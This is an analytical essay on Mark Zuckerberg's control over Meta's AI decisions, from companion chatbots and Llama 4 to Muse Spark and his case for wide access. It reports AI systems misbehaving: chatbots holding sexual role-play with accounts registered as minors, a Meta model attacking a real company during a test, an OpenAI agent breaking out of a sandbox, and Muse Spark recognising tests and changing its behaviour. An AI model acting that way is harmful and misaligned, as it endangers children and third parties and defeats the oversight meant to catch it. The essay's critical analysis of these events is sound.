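In the autumn of 2024, Zuckerberg scolded managers for being slow to make the bots more like human friends, and asked why they needed such strict limits. "I missed out on Snapchat and TikTok, I won't miss on this," employees remembered him saying. Ending romantic role-play was by then out of the question, so safety staff lobbied for narrower limits that would stop characters from posing as minors and keep minors away from any bot capable of sexual role-play. Zuckerberg at first vetoed a proposal to restrict companions to older teenagers, The Wall Street Journal reported.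 After staff won support from more senior executives, he agreed to bar registered teen accounts from bots made by users. A Meta spokesman denied that he had resisted adding safeguards.

Meta AI itself stayed open to everyone aged 13 and over. When reporters began testing it in January 2025, it took part in sexual role-play with accounts registered to 13-year-olds, even when the tester began by stating an age and school grade. Meta called the testing manipulative and the scenario "so manufactured that it's not just fringe, it's hypothetical". Its own staff had found much the same behavior, and one had written in an internal note that the AI would "violate its rules" within a few prompts with a user who claimed to be 13.

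That note matters for judging Zuckerberg's role because it means the model was breaking even the rules he had accepted. Stricter wording alone would not have fixed this. An age limit or an off switch for parents, both of which he reportedly turned down, would have helped however badly the model behaved.

### The rules Reuters published

In August 2025 Reuters reported on Meta's internal guidelines for its chatbots, which a letter from the Office of Senator Markey (2025) identifies as "GenAI: Content Risk Standards". Under these rules it was "acceptable to engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual", so a chatbot that did this was not breaking them. Meta's legal and ethics teams had approved the rules, according to the OECD's *Meta AI Chatbots Allowed Harmful Interactions with Children and Spread Misinformation* (2025), an AI-generated summary in its AI incident catalogue.

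Meta said that the passage was an error and that it was changing its policies. A simple slip seems unlikely, because the passage fits the romance bots for under-18s that employees had discussed in March 2024. It is unclear whether Zuckerberg ever saw the sentence. The evidence about him comes from the meetings and messages, and none of it shows him approving this document.

### Verdict, judgment and settlement

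New Mexico's case went to trial in two stages. On March 24, 2026, a jury found that Meta had broken the state's consumer protection law 75,000 times by misinforming people about risks on its platforms. At the maximum of $5,000 each, the penalty came to $375 million. Judge Bryan Biedscheid then heard the state's claim that the platforms were a public nuisance, meaning an unreasonable interference with a right that everyone shares. He agreed on August 6 and ordered Meta to pay another $567 million, most of it for treating young people.

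Very little of Judge Biedscheid's long ruling, the New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026), concerns chatbots. He relied on testimony from Brian Levine, an expert on child exploitation, that adults and adolescents can misuse the bots to create sexualised conversations. Biedscheid also noted that Meta had spent much of the trial describing how hard teenagers work to get around its safety tools, yet "expressed exasperated surprise" that they did not use chatbots as instructed. He thought such misuse was to be expected, as Clegg had.

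Judge Biedscheid ordered Meta to "prohibit and prevent" romantic or sexualised conversations between its chatbots and New Mexico users under 18. Meta must also stop adults in the state from using the bots to simulate or discuss such interactions with a minor. "Prevent" sets a demanding standard, given how often the model had failed to follow its instructions. But the order has gaps. Biedscheid excluded WhatsApp from his orders, although Meta AI runs there too, and he refused to appoint a monitor, so Meta will report on its own compliance twice a year.

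The order may not have much effect for a long time. It covers only New Mexico and sets no deadline for Meta, which said it would appeal (PBS, *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta*, 2026). Torrez expected the appeal to take "months, if not years" (KANW, 2026). Meta's obligations last five years, but that period pauses during an appeal if the company posts a bond.

Torrez had alleged that Meta, "driven by Zuckerberg", rejected its safety staff's advice on chatbots. Biedscheid ruled for Torrez based on the company's conduct. He did not mention Zuckerberg in the ruling or decide whether that allegation was true.

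A much larger settlement followed on August 26, when 51 attorneys general ended a separate lawsuit over compulsive use of Facebook and Instagram. Meta will pay the states up to $17 billion over ten years, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026). Teenagers get a default limit of two hours a day and a block at night, which only a parent can lift, and an independent auditor will check Meta's compliance. The court entered the judgment the same day, according to PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026). None of the terms California listed concerns chatbots. Phil Weiser, Colorado's attorney general, called chatbots "a comparable concern" that day, and Whitford and Miller (2026), in *AI chatbots offer next front for US state AGs following Meta settlement*,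 expected the states to turn to them next.

In October 2026, a judge ordered Meta to pay New Mexico $25 billion in a case about privacy and content moderation on Facebook, ABC News' *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users* (2026) reported. The order has nothing to do with companions.

### What made Meta change

Apart from the limit that staff won in late 2024, the early changes followed press reports. After The Wall Street Journal showed Meta its findings, the company made a separate version of Meta AI for teen accounts that would go no further than kissing, and limited explicit talk in its licensed celebrity voices. Just before the Journal published its report, Meta AI still often went along with romantic role-play, even when a tester claimed to be underage.

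The Office of Senator Blackburn (2025) published a letter to Zuckerberg three days after the article appeared. On May 7 more than 80 organisations asked him to withdraw companion bots from everyone under 18 (Fairplay (2025)), and a group of state attorneys general wrote later that month. All these letters drew on the newspaper's reporting. They seem to have achieved little by themselves, because the rule allowing romantic talk with children was still in place when Reuters exposed it in August. Meta changed the rule after that report. More letters followed, including one from 44 attorneys general to 13 technology companies.

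In January 2026 Meta removed teenagers' access to AI characters altogether until a new version was ready. The campaigners had asked for this eight months earlier. The announcement came less than two weeks before the New Mexico trial opened, so the lawsuit was a likely reason, though a year of bad publicity may have been enough. Biedscheid later wrote that Meta had made "significant improvements" to its protections for adolescents in general during the case.

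Teenagers could still use the Meta AI assistant, and Meta added ways for parents to monitor their use. In July it announced that it would alert parents when a teenager's chats suggest a risk of suicide, according to ABC News' *Meta says it will alert parents if teen AI chats suggest suicide* (2026). In October it began letting parents see the topics their children ask about in the Meta AI app, but not the conversations, according to Hutchinson's *Meta adds parental oversight to Meta AI app* (2026). A list of topics gives parents less control than the off switch that staff had wanted in 2024.

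Journalists got the fastest results, and they relied on employees willing to talk. But Meta can reverse a change it made voluntarily. If the New Mexico order survives the appeal, Meta will have to keep sexualised chatbots away from minors in that state for five years, whatever Zuckerberg thinks of the policy.

### How far this carries over to catastrophic risk

The companion episode is good evidence that Zuckerberg has the final say at Meta. He was involved in details as small as which age group could use one type of bot. Child safety staff could advise and lobby him, but nobody at the company could overrule him. Directors do not appear in the newspaper's account or in the messages Reuters described. A researcher worried about a dangerous model would face the same chief executive. A manager might also tell the researcher that "Mark's decision" had settled the matter, and the researcher would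 have no easy way to check.

This episode is weaker evidence about what Zuckerberg would decide about catastrophic risks. He apparently saw the companions partly as a question of free expression, and someone who is relaxed about racy chatbots could still be very strict about a model that could help make a pathogen. He also gave way when enough senior people pressed him, but that took months, even though his staff had test results showing the problem. Warnings about a catastrophe that has never happened would be easier to dismiss.

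The outside pressure would be harder to repeat. A reporter could expose the companions by opening an account and chatting with them, and Meta could change them quickly because they ran on its own servers. Few newsrooms could test whether a model helps with biological weapons, and if Meta had already published the model's weights, it could not recall them after a story ran.

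## Founding a superintelligence lab, 2025

The chatbots that Zuckerberg wanted to make more like human friends ran on Llama, which by early 2025 was falling behind its rivals. Meta had delayed Llama 4 several times because it did worse than expected on technical tests, according to a report in The Information summarised by MT Newswires' *Meta Platforms Plans to Debut Llama 4 AI Model in April* (2025). The company released two Llama 4 models on Saturday, April 5. Zuckerberg explained the weekend launch by saying "that's when it was ready", according to dig.watch's *Meta faces backlash over Llama 4 release*.

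### What went wrong with Llama 4

Meta promoted one of the two models, Maverick, with a high ranking on LMArena, a website where people ask two anonymous chatbots a question and vote for the better answer. Testers found that Maverick did much worse elsewhere. The Decoder reported that Meta acknowledged entering an "experimental chat version", not the version people could download. LMArena said Meta's reading of its policy "did not match what we expect from model providers" and tightened its rules, according to Birchtree's *Meta got tricky with LLM benchmarks*.

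LMArena's old rules had not forbidden custom versions, as Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* pointed out, and Meta had at least put the word "Experimental" in the model's name. But voters on such sites reward an agreeable manner, and Meta had tuned its entry to please them. Developers could therefore learn little from the ranking about the model they were getting. The ordinary version placed lower when it was added to the site, as *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* (2025) described.

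An anonymous poster on a Chinese website, who claimed to have resigned from Meta over the matter, made a worse accusation. According to a translation in Neowin's *Meta pushes back on Llama 4 benchmark cheating allegations*, the poster said that company leaders had suggested mixing test questions into the training data to make the scores look acceptable. *If the Benchmark Model Is Different, the Benchmark Is Lying* (2026) reports that Ahmad Al-Dahle, who ran generative AI at Meta, called the claim "simply not true". An anonymous post is weak evidence, although Meta's own conduct had made the company easier to suspect.

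The Decoder found that Llama 4 cost up to ten times less to use than OpenAI's GPT-4o. *Llama 4 is a technical triumph and a strategic stumble* argued that the launch should have been strong, and quoted Nathan Lambert as saying that Meta "nuked their release vibes".

The third and largest model, Behemoth, was in more serious trouble. Meta had announced it with 2 trillion parameters, about five times as many as the largest Llama 3.1, and said it beat some of the best closed models on science and mathematics tests. The company had planned to release it in April, then June, then "fall or later", according to The Decoder's summary of Wall Street Journal reporting, *Meta's Behemoth AI model delay signals struggles to match new paradigms*. Engineers were struggling to improve it. Senior executives blamed the team that had built Llama 4, according to *Why Meta reportedly delayed its Behemoth AI model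 rollout* (Nusca, 2025), which adds that OpenAI had run into similar limits.

Meta held Behemoth back because it wasn't good enough, so the delay isn't evidence either way about whether Zuckerberg would hold back a model that was very good but dangerous.

### Buying a new team

In late May Meta split its AI staff into a products team led by Connor Hayes and the group that built Llama, co-led by Al-Dahle, as The Verge Today's *Meta splits its AI team to speed up rollouts* reported. That arrangement lasted about a month. Zuckerberg was frustrated by the reaction to Llama 4 and had begun personally recruiting about 50 people for a new laboratory, according to Capital Brief's *Meta to take US$15b Scale stake, CEO to lead 'superintelligence' lab*, which cited Bloomberg.

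Zuckerberg first tried to buy whole companies. Safe Superintelligence, founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, turned him down, and so did the AI search company Perplexity. On June 12, Meta announced that it would invest $14.3 billion in Scale AI, which prepares and labels training data for AI developers. Fortune (2025) reported that Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, would join Meta to work on superintelligence while keeping his seat on Scale's board.

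The price suggests how badly Zuckerberg wanted Wang. Meta got 49% of Scale at a valuation of about $29 billion, but investors had valued the company at only $13.8 billion the year before. At the earlier valuation, the stake would have cost about $6.8 billion, which is $7.5 billion less. Some of that difference may reflect Scale's growth, and Meta also got priority access to Scale's data services. Wang's cash and equity in the deal came to more than $5 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Meta Taps Scale's 'AI Whisperer' Wang to Speed AI Turnaround* (2025). He was 28 and would report directly to Zuckerberg.

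Meta then recruited researchers, including some from OpenAI. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that Meta was offering signing bonuses of up to $100 million, though as a rival he had reason to make Meta look desperate. In *Mark Zuckerberg overhauled Meta's entire AI org in a risky, multibillion-dollar bet*, Goldman (2025) called offers of that size rumoured. She also reported that OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, compared the losses to someone "breaking into our home", and that OpenAI was adjusting its own pay in response.

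### The June memo

Zuckerberg announced Meta Superintelligence Labs to employees on June 30, in a memo that Fortune (2025) printed in full. The new organisation included the Llama teams, the AI product groups, FAIR (the research lab LeCun had built up) and a new lab to develop the next generation of models. Wang would lead it as chief AI officer. Nat Friedman, an investor and former head of the software site GitHub, would partner with him and lead products and applied research. Zuckerberg wanted to reach the frontier "in the next year or so".

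He also named eleven researchers hired from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and briefly described what each had done. Their work included reasoning, voice, image generation and running models efficiently. He credited none of them with safety work and did not mention safety anywhere in the memo. Because the memo was a recruiting announcement, the omission does not show that he was unconcerned about safety, though he did mention smart glasses in it.

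Near the end, Zuckerberg listed the reasons Meta could deliver superintelligence. It could pay for more computing than smaller labs, and it had experience building products for billions of people. He then wrote that "our company structure allows us to move with vastly greater conviction and boldness".

He didn't say which feature of the structure he meant, but the most likely one is his majority of the votes. In *Note from Mark Zuckerberg* (2016), he had told investors that a founder-led structure helped Facebook "resist the short term pressures" that hurt companies, and that he saw more "bold moves" ahead. If this reading is right, he was telling his staff that nobody could stop him and presenting it as an advantage over other labs. It probably was an advantage for people deciding whether to join a project that might lose money for years.

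### Whose approval he needed

Meta's shareholders had no vote on these decisions, because Delaware law doesn't require one when a company buys a minority stake for cash, builds data centres or pays its engineers very large sums.

Under guidelines that took effect on June 1, 2025, Meta's directors review significant transactions and approve them "if appropriate". They also develop the standards managers use to decide which deals to submit. The board could therefore have required a vote on the Scale deal, but the guidelines don't show whether it did, and no report of a vote has surfaced. The directors very likely considered the purchase, since it equaled more than three quarters of that quarter's $18.3 billion profit. They could have refused it, but they knew Zuckerberg could replace them.

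The deal's structure may also have spared Meta some outside scrutiny. Meta's stake in Scale carries no votes, according to Axios' *Meta finalizes $15 billion deal for Scale AI stake* (2025). American merger rules generally require companies to notify the government before large purchases of voting shares, but not of non-voting shares. *Meta Befriends Scale AI* (2025) compares the terms to earlier deals in which Microsoft, Amazon and Google hired the leaders of AI start-ups without buying the companies outright. Regulators can still investigate such a deal afterwards, but the start-up's leaders will already have changed employers.

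### "Personal Superintelligence"

On July 30, Zuckerberg explained the lab's purpose in a short public letter, Meta's *Personal Superintelligence* (2025). He wrote that Meta had seen "glimpses of our AI systems improving themselves", that the improvement was slow but undeniable, and that superintelligence was now in sight. He thought the rest of the decade would probably determine the technology's path.

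In 2017 Zuckerberg had called people who drummed up doomsday scenarios irresponsible, and in 2024 he had classed the idea of AI causing a catastrophe in pursuit of a goal as science fiction. By 2025 he accepted one of the main premises of people worried about AI, that machines more capable than humans might arrive within years. He did not accept their conclusion, and remained "extremely optimistic".

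Zuckerberg wrote that "others in the industry" wanted superintelligence "directed centrally towards automating all valuable work", with humanity living on a dole of what it produced. Meta, he said, would instead give everyone a superintelligence of their own to use for whatever they valued. He did not name the rivals he meant. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already sold assistants to individuals, so Meta differed from them less than he suggested.

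Zuckerberg imagined an AI that knows its users deeply and works through glasses that see what they see and hear what they hear. If it runs on Meta's servers, Meta decides what it will and won't do. Because Zuckerberg controls Meta, billions of people would direct their own assistants only within limits he set. Open weights would have addressed this problem, but in the same letter he was less willing to promise them than he had been before.

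Zuckerberg wrote two sentences about safety, saying that superintelligence would raise "novel safety concerns", so Meta would have to be rigorous about reducing the risks and careful about what it released openly. He then returned to empowering people "as much as possible". He did not name any of the concerns or say who would decide what was too dangerous to publish. He also didn't mention the Frontier AI Framework, which Meta had released less than six months earlier to deal with that question.

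Zuckerberg wrote in the letter that AI could become "a force focused on replacing large swaths of society". Nolan counted this among the letter's risks, but Zuckerberg was describing a purpose that companies might choose for the technology. That possibility gives Meta no particular reason to keep weights private, since a closed model can replace workers just as well as an open one. Zuckerberg didn't mention in the letter the dangers that would justify withholding weights, such as help with biological weapons.

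### What he told investors that afternoon

Meta reported its quarterly results the same day. On the call with analysts, Douglas Anmuth of JPMorgan asked Zuckerberg whether his thinking about open source had changed as Meta pursued superintelligence and "even greater returns" on its spending. Zuckerberg answered that it hadn't particularly changed, because Meta had never released everything, and that he expected Meta to remain a leader in open models (Meta, *Second Quarter 2025 Results Conference Call*, 2025).

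But he gave two reasons for holding some models back. The first, which he had not mentioned in the letter, was that models were becoming too big for most outsiders to use, so publishing one might be "primarily helping competitors". The second was safety.

Size alone is a poor reason for keeping a model's weights private. Behemoth has 2 trillion parameters, and if each takes up one byte, the weights fill 2,000 gigabytes. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip of the time, holds 80 gigabytes, so somebody would need 25 of them just to load the model. The largest Llama 3.1 needs about six on the same assumption. Few hobbyists own either set of chips, but cloud companies do, and they can run a large open model for thousands of small customers, as they did with Llama 3.1.

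Not wanting to help competitors is a better reason to withhold models, at least for Meta. Engadget's *Is Mark Zuckerberg flip flopping on open source AI?* compared Zuckerberg's answer with his 2024 letter, in which he argued that publishing a model gave away no massive advantage. By 2025 Meta was about to spend far more on its next models, and that April it had been planning to sell businesses access to Llama, according to MT Newswires. His 2024 case for openness had depended partly on Meta not selling such access.

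The size argument is also in tension with the safety argument, because a model too big for most people to run is too big for most criminals. Its users would mainly be governments, large companies and the customers of whoever hosts it. Zuckerberg could reasonably reply that a hostile government is reason enough to worry. But the size, safety and competition arguments are all reasons to keep weights private, so if Meta closed a model, outsiders could not tell which one was his reason. They would learn more if he refused to publish a dangerous model even though publishing it would make Meta money.

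Elsewhere on the call, he called self-improvement "a very important area of research". He reasoned that a system meant to become smarter than people can't learn only from them, so it must find a way to improve itself. As an example, he said teams had used Llama 4 to build agents that could improve Facebook's algorithm, though only in low volume so far. Many safety researchers regard self-improvement as especially dangerous, because each improvement can speed up the next and leave less time to test the result. In that answer he discussed products, discoveries and how to run the company, but did not mention the novel safety concerns he had written about that morning.

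### The bill, and who objected to it

Meta's capital spending was $28 billion in 2023. By July 2025 the company expected to spend $66 billion to $72 billion that year, mostly on data centres and servers. Zuckerberg called the programme "a massive bet". One planned site, Hyperion, could eventually draw five gigawatts, about the output of five large nuclear reactors.

In its results for the last quarter of 2025, Meta forecast that it would spend another $115 billion to $135 billion in 2026, and it later raised the top of that range to $145 billion. That is about twice what it had expected to spend in 2025 and roughly 72% of its revenue that year.

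Only part of this money goes to the superintelligence lab. Meta also uses AI to choose posts and advertisements, where it was already producing returns. A new recommendation model had increased the number of people who acted on an ad by roughly 5% on Instagram and 3% on Facebook. But Susan Li, the chief financial officer, told analysts that generative AI would not bring in meaningful revenue in 2025 or 2026.

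Investors reacted well at first. Meta's shares rose by as much as 11% in after-hours trading on July 30, according to Axios' *Meta shares soar 10% on big earnings beat as Zuckerberg predicts "superintelligence"* (2025). Revenue had grown by 22%, so investors may have been responding more to the advertising business than to the letter. Zuckerberg didn't need to rely on his voting control that day, but he was in a weaker position after the $214 billion fall in Meta's market value in late October. The first spending forecast for 2026 came three months later, and even its low end was well above what Meta had spent in any previous year.

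Meta's shares rallied in July 2025 on the day Zuckerberg announced that superintelligence was in sight. The rally would have given little comfort to a shareholder who feared superintelligence itself.

### Reorganisations, departures and lost checks

Meta reorganised its AI staff again in August, into four teams, and froze hiring. *Mark Zuckerberg says this Superintelligence Labs team has a flat leadership structure* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) described the most important team, TBD Lab, which had about 50 members and worked on the new models. Zuckerberg said he was closely involved in its hiring and operations but set it no deadlines. He thought the best research came from the smallest group able to "hold the whole thing in their head". One recruit, Ethan Knight, went back to OpenAI after less than a month.

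Meta's earlier AI leaders were leaving. *Meta Befriends Scale AI* noted that Joelle Pineau, who ran FAIR, had already left. LeCun announced in November 2025 that he would leave at the end of the year to found a start-up. Wang, who was less than half LeCun's age and not a scientist, now oversaw his lab. LeCun had long doubted that language models like Llama could lead to human-level intelligence, and Meta was about to spend more than $100 billion in a year, much of it on such models.

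When LeCun and Pineau left, Meta lost two senior scientists with reputations of their own, who could tell Zuckerberg he was wrong about the technology without much fear for their careers. It also lost two of the three people who had argued hardest for open weights in 2023, though the third, the technology chief Andrew Bosworth, stayed. Their departures did not remove a check on catastrophic risk, since LeCun had called people who feared AI catastrophe preposterous and Pineau had played down the Chinese army researchers' use of Llama.

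Losing that kind of independence matters because Zuckerberg had released Llama 2 only after weeks of argument among his staff. In 2025 he chose the core team himself, paid its members extraordinarily well and put them under a man who reported to him, so the people closest to a dangerous model would owe him their jobs. They could still threaten to leave, and Knight's quick return to OpenAI showed how easily they could go. But a group picked for its eagerness to build superintelligence quickly may be slow to object to a release.

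Meta doesn't seem to have had a safety veto for Zuckerberg to abolish in 2025. The company had broken up its Responsible AI team in 2023 and moved most of the members into product and infrastructure groups. A spokesperson said this would bring them closer to product development, and ITPro's *Meta ditching its responsible AI team doesn't bode well* granted that the idea made some sense. Safety staff who sit with the engineers can catch problems early, but they also work for managers who want to ship products.

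The board added one check, its risk and strategy committee, in the same month that Zuckerberg founded the lab. But one director, Dina Powell McCormick, later joined management and now helps lead Meta Compute, the group responsible for the computing build-out, according to the company's proxy statement (Meta, 2026).

Moving fast got Zuckerberg much of what he wanted. Less than three months after the Llama 4 launch, he had a new leader, a new organisation and a group of researchers that few companies could match. In 2026 the lab produced Muse Spark, a closed model. But the speed of the reorganisation was hard on other employees. *Inside the revolt at Meta's Applied AI unit* (Stan, 2026) reports that by June 2026 the 6,500-person unit was in open revolt because Meta had drafted skilled engineers to label data. Bosworth himself called the reorganisation "atrocious".

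That same month, Meta hired a group of safety specialists from the start-up Virtue AI, including its co-founders Bo Li, Dawn Song and Sanmi Koyejo. About three months later it let them go. "Unfortunately, the arrangement didn't work out as planned," a spokesperson told Gold (2026), *Meta parts ways with Virtue AI*. The company blamed a clash of working styles and said the lab was still focused on safety and alignment, according to a Korean news report, 전 (2026), *메타, AI 안전 전문가들 영입 3개월 만에 해고*. This explanation may be true, since small teams often fit badly into large companies. Either way, outside experts who might have become an independent voice on safety had little time to do so.

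## From a closed model back to open weights, 2026

Meta Superintelligence Labs released its first model, Muse Spark, on April 8, 2026, and Meta's shares rose 6%. Wang's team had spent nine months rebuilding Meta's technology from scratch, according to The Next Web's *Meta’s Muse Spark is here* (2026), and the model now powered the Meta AI assistant in Meta's apps. Meta kept the weights private, so nobody outside the company could download, examine or alter the model. Bloomberg's *Meta Debuts First AI Model From New Superintelligence Group* (2026) reported that Meta would not publish its design or code either.

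Kahn (2026) called Muse Spark a bellwether for Zuckerberg's multibillion-dollar AI push in *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang*. The day Meta unveiled the model, Zuckerberg wrote on Threads that the Muse family would include "new open source models", according to Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026).

### Why Meta kept Muse Spark closed

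BestHub's interview summary, *Alexandr Wang on Meta*, reports Wang saying that Meta kept the model closed because it had triggered safety checks on biochemistry, cyber capabilities and loss of control. He added that decisions about open releases would depend on rigorous security tests.

Meta's own test results support only part of this account. On launch day the company replaced its Frontier AI Framework with the Advanced AI Scaling Framework, which Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) called more rigorous. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, dated April 28, gives the results under the new framework. Meta rated the model "high risk" for chemical and biological weapons before safeguards, because it could not rule out that the model would materially help an attacker. It rated both cybersecurity and loss of control "moderate or lower". Meta gave the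 cybersecurity rating mostly because Muse Spark wasn't good enough at hacking. It solved 65% of the challenges in one test, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had solved 93% of nearly the same set.

The chemical and biological rating was a good reason to withhold the weights. Meta brought the risk down to "moderate or lower" by training the model to refuse dangerous requests, detecting people who kept trying to misuse it, and monitoring possible attackers over time. Meta can detect and monitor misuse only while the model runs on its own servers, and anyone with the weights can train the refusals away. The high refusal rates, such as 98% in one biology test, also came from the assistant as Meta deployed it. The company had shown that Muse Spark was acceptable inside Meta AI, but not that it was safe to download.

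However, the safety explanation is less compelling because, on tests in the same report, a model that people could already download was about as dangerous as the one Meta was withholding. Meta tested how well Muse Spark could get past the practical obstacles to a chemical or biological attack, and compared it with three open models that it did not name. The best open model scored lower than Muse Spark on chemical threats (53 to 67) but higher on biological threats (56 to 50), and the two tied at 92 on carrying out a plan.

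In July 2025 Zuckerberg had worried about "primarily helping competitors", but the leading labs had little to learn from Muse Spark. *Life After Llama* noted that the model led on some health and image tests but fell short in coding and in agentic work (long tasks that a model carries out by itself). By Zuckerberg's reasoning in 2024, a company in that position gives up very little by publishing its model.

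That reasoning had also depended on Meta not selling access to its models, and this was changing. When version 1.1 came out on July 9, Fortune (2026) quoted Zuckerberg as saying that Meta was focused on delivering strong models "at very low cost". A month later he described plans to auction extra computing power to people who wanted more than the free service. Meta needed something to charge for, with capital spending forecast at up to $145 billion for the year, and it is hard to charge much for a model that any cloud company can download and host.

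Meta had a good safety reason to keep Muse Spark closed, and a commercial reason that would have applied even if the tests had found nothing. The evidence from April isn't enough to determine which reason led to the decision, but Meta's later releases help answer that question.

### A Meta model breaks into another company

On August 5, Meta disclosed that one of its models had hacked another company during a cybersecurity test, but did not name the company. Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* identified the model as Muse Spark 1.1. One person familiar with the matter said the model had changed the other company's internal systems.

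Irregular, an outside firm that tests models for Meta, had been running a "capture the flag" exercise, in which a contestant attacks practice computers to find something hidden on them. Testers normally run such exercises in a sandbox, an environment with no connection to the outside world. This environment had a connection by mistake, and the model attacked a real target.

Meta blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular" in a statement to CBS News' *Meta says its AI model breached a third-party company during testing*. Irregular said the problem was the same one Anthropic had disclosed the week before and involved no "sandbox escape or a sophisticated cyber action", according to The Nightly's *Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 AI model hacked another company during cybersecurity testing* (2026). Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) reports that a few weeks earlier an OpenAI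 agent had found and exploited an unknown flaw to reach the internet, while at Meta and Anthropic people had left the connection open.

Irregular's defence is only partly reassuring. If the break-in involved no sophisticated action, a model with modest hacking skills can do real damage to a poorly defended company. Meta had rated the previous version's cyber risk as moderate or lower largely because that version's hacking skills were modest.

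Meta said very little about what had happened. Huo (2026), in *Meta AI breaches external firm during security testing sandbox error*, called its statement "very brief and vague". A spokesperson promised Fortune (2026) a "full retrospective", but Meta appears not to have published one by early December. In an August 7 letter, Senator Lisa Blunt Rochester of Delaware asked Zuckerberg for a time-stamped account of the incident (Office of Senator Blunt Rochester, 2026). She also asked whether anyone at Meta had been watching the test in real time, and who at the company could approve running a model with weaker refusals. She wanted answers by September 7.

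Keeping the weights private did not prevent this accident, because developers have to test closed models too. But it meant that Meta and Irregular could stop the test, go through the records and contact the victim. If a stranger makes the same mistake with a downloaded model, there may be nobody who knows about it or is willing to report it.

### "The Future is for Everyone"

Five days after the disclosure, Zuckerberg published *The Future is for Everyone*, a Meta essay of about 6,500 words. In it he mentioned a recent security incident at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share open models, but not the incident involving Meta's own model.

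Zuckerberg argues that a single superintelligence could not be benevolent to everyone, because people have opposing interests and values and it would have to put some people's values ahead of others'. He does not think more time or better engineering would fix this. He wants safety to come from a balance of power, as in a democracy, where people and institutions with competing interests check each other. If only a few companies, governments or AI systems held superintelligence, nobody could check them. So he wants to give it to everyone, and he is wary of restricting what individuals can do with AI, because restrictions concentrate power in whoever is exempt. He thinks the most dangerous course is for leading labs to train powerful models and keep them for themselves.

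He is right that no training method will settle what a good life is, and a company that claimed to have built a benevolent ruler would deserve suspicion. But much of the work on alignment, the effort to make AI do what people intend, has the more modest goal of building models that don't deceive their users or resist being switched off. People who disagree about almost everything else can agree on that goal. We shouldn't put one AI in charge, because it can't please everyone, but that is a poor reason to expect little from alignment.

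Zuckerberg's plan still depends on alignment, because he wants each person's agent to serve that person's goals. He expects the market to produce that alignment. He reasons that people won't adopt agents they don't trust, so if billions of people are using and scrutinising them, "we will have solved alignment to individuals' interests".

Teenagers' wide use of Meta's companion chatbots didn't prove that the chatbots served their interests. A more capable system might also behave well only while people were checking. Apollo Research, an independent testing group, found that Muse Spark showed signs of recognising tests more often than any other model it had examined. Meta found that this changed the model's behaviour in 3 of 20 evaluations, none of which concerned dangerous capabilities. But in a footnote to its safety report, Meta conceded that a sufficiently sophisticated model could adjust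 its answers to make a whole evaluation look credible, and that behavioural tests alone can't rule this out. Ordinary users would be less able to notice than Meta's testers.

### The lawyer and the hacker

Zuckerberg illustrates the balance of power with a thought experiment about a superintelligent lawyer. If only one person had such a lawyer, that person could win in court even when the facts were against them. If everyone had one, he argues, justice would be fairer and more efficient than it is now.

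This is his best example, because courts are designed for a contest between two sides. A judge enforces the rules, each side gets to answer the other, and the loser can usually appeal. When both lawyers improve, much of the advantage cancels out. But it matters that the lawyers are equally good, and Zuckerberg's auction for extra computing power would let a bank buy more hours of thought than its customer could afford. Even so, many people who now have no lawyer would be better off.

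His second example is hacking. He writes that one person with a superintelligence for cybersecurity could break into almost any system, but that if everyone had one, they would use it to harden and update every system, making all systems safer than they are today.

In a cyberattack there is no judge, and the attacker doesn't wait for a reply. Whether spreading the technology helps depends on which side it speeds up more. To take invented numbers, suppose that after a software flaw becomes known, attackers need 30 days to exploit it and hospitals need 60 days to install the fix. The hospitals are exposed for 30 days. If AI halves both times, they are exposed for only 15, and Zuckerberg is right that spreading the technology helps. But suppose AI cuts the attackers' time to 3 days and the hospitals' time only to 40, because they still have to test the fix and schedule downtime. The hospitals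 are then exposed for 37 days, longer than before, even though both sides have the same AI and both have become faster. Writing a fix is only part of defending a system, and AI may do much less to speed up the rest.

Zuckerberg answers that, in the long run, superintelligence will make most of the world's code verifiably secure. That may well happen, and it would be a good reason to think defenders will eventually win, but it doesn't help much in the meantime, as he partly acknowledges. He proposes that labs lend engineers to the government to protect critical infrastructure, and share unfinished versions of new models with the government so that officials can start fixing weaknesses before the public gets access.

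These proposals are sensible, but they rely on defenders having something that everyone else lacks. Zuckerberg writes that defenders "must always have a greater balance of power and resources", which is an argument for an imbalance, such as the head start defenders get while the best models stay closed.

As evidence that open models already help defenders, Zuckerberg said Hugging Face had relied on them to patch vulnerabilities. Fortune reported that two OpenAI models had escaped from a test and breached the company. Open models therefore helped repair a breach caused by a closed lab's models, which is a fair point in Zuckerberg's favour. But Hugging Face employs many AI engineers, and most hospitals and water utilities would find it harder to do the same.

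Zuckerberg's argument is weakest where a single attack could do enormous and irreversible damage, as with an engineered disease, which he discusses separately. If one person in ten million would use superhuman help to attempt mass murder, giving that help to three billion people would equip 300 attackers. The other users would not offset them the way opposing lawyers offset each other, because only one attacker has to succeed. Defenders would also have better AI and might catch nearly all of the attackers.

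The essay defends wide access and open weights with much the same argument, but they are different. Meta could give everyone a free assistant and still keep the weights on its own servers, in which case it would decide what everyone's assistant was allowed to do. Releasing the weights would take that power away from Meta, and the company could no longer stop anyone from misusing the model. Each choice reduces one of the dangers Zuckerberg worries about and makes the other worse.

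In the essay, Zuckerberg also promises a fully private mode in which even Meta can't see what a person's agent is doing. This would protect people from both their government and Meta. But two of the three safeguards that made Muse Spark acceptable in April involved watching for malicious users, which Meta can't easily do in conversations it can't see.

### Self-improving AI and computing power

Zuckerberg himself raises the biggest problem for his argument. Once AI systems can improve themselves, he writes, any lab that doesn't let its system use substantial computing power for this will fall behind. He imagines a system that learns to get 100 times as much intelligence out of each gigawatt of electricity. With a fraction of the world's computing power, it could outweigh everyone else combined and become the single superintelligence he fears.

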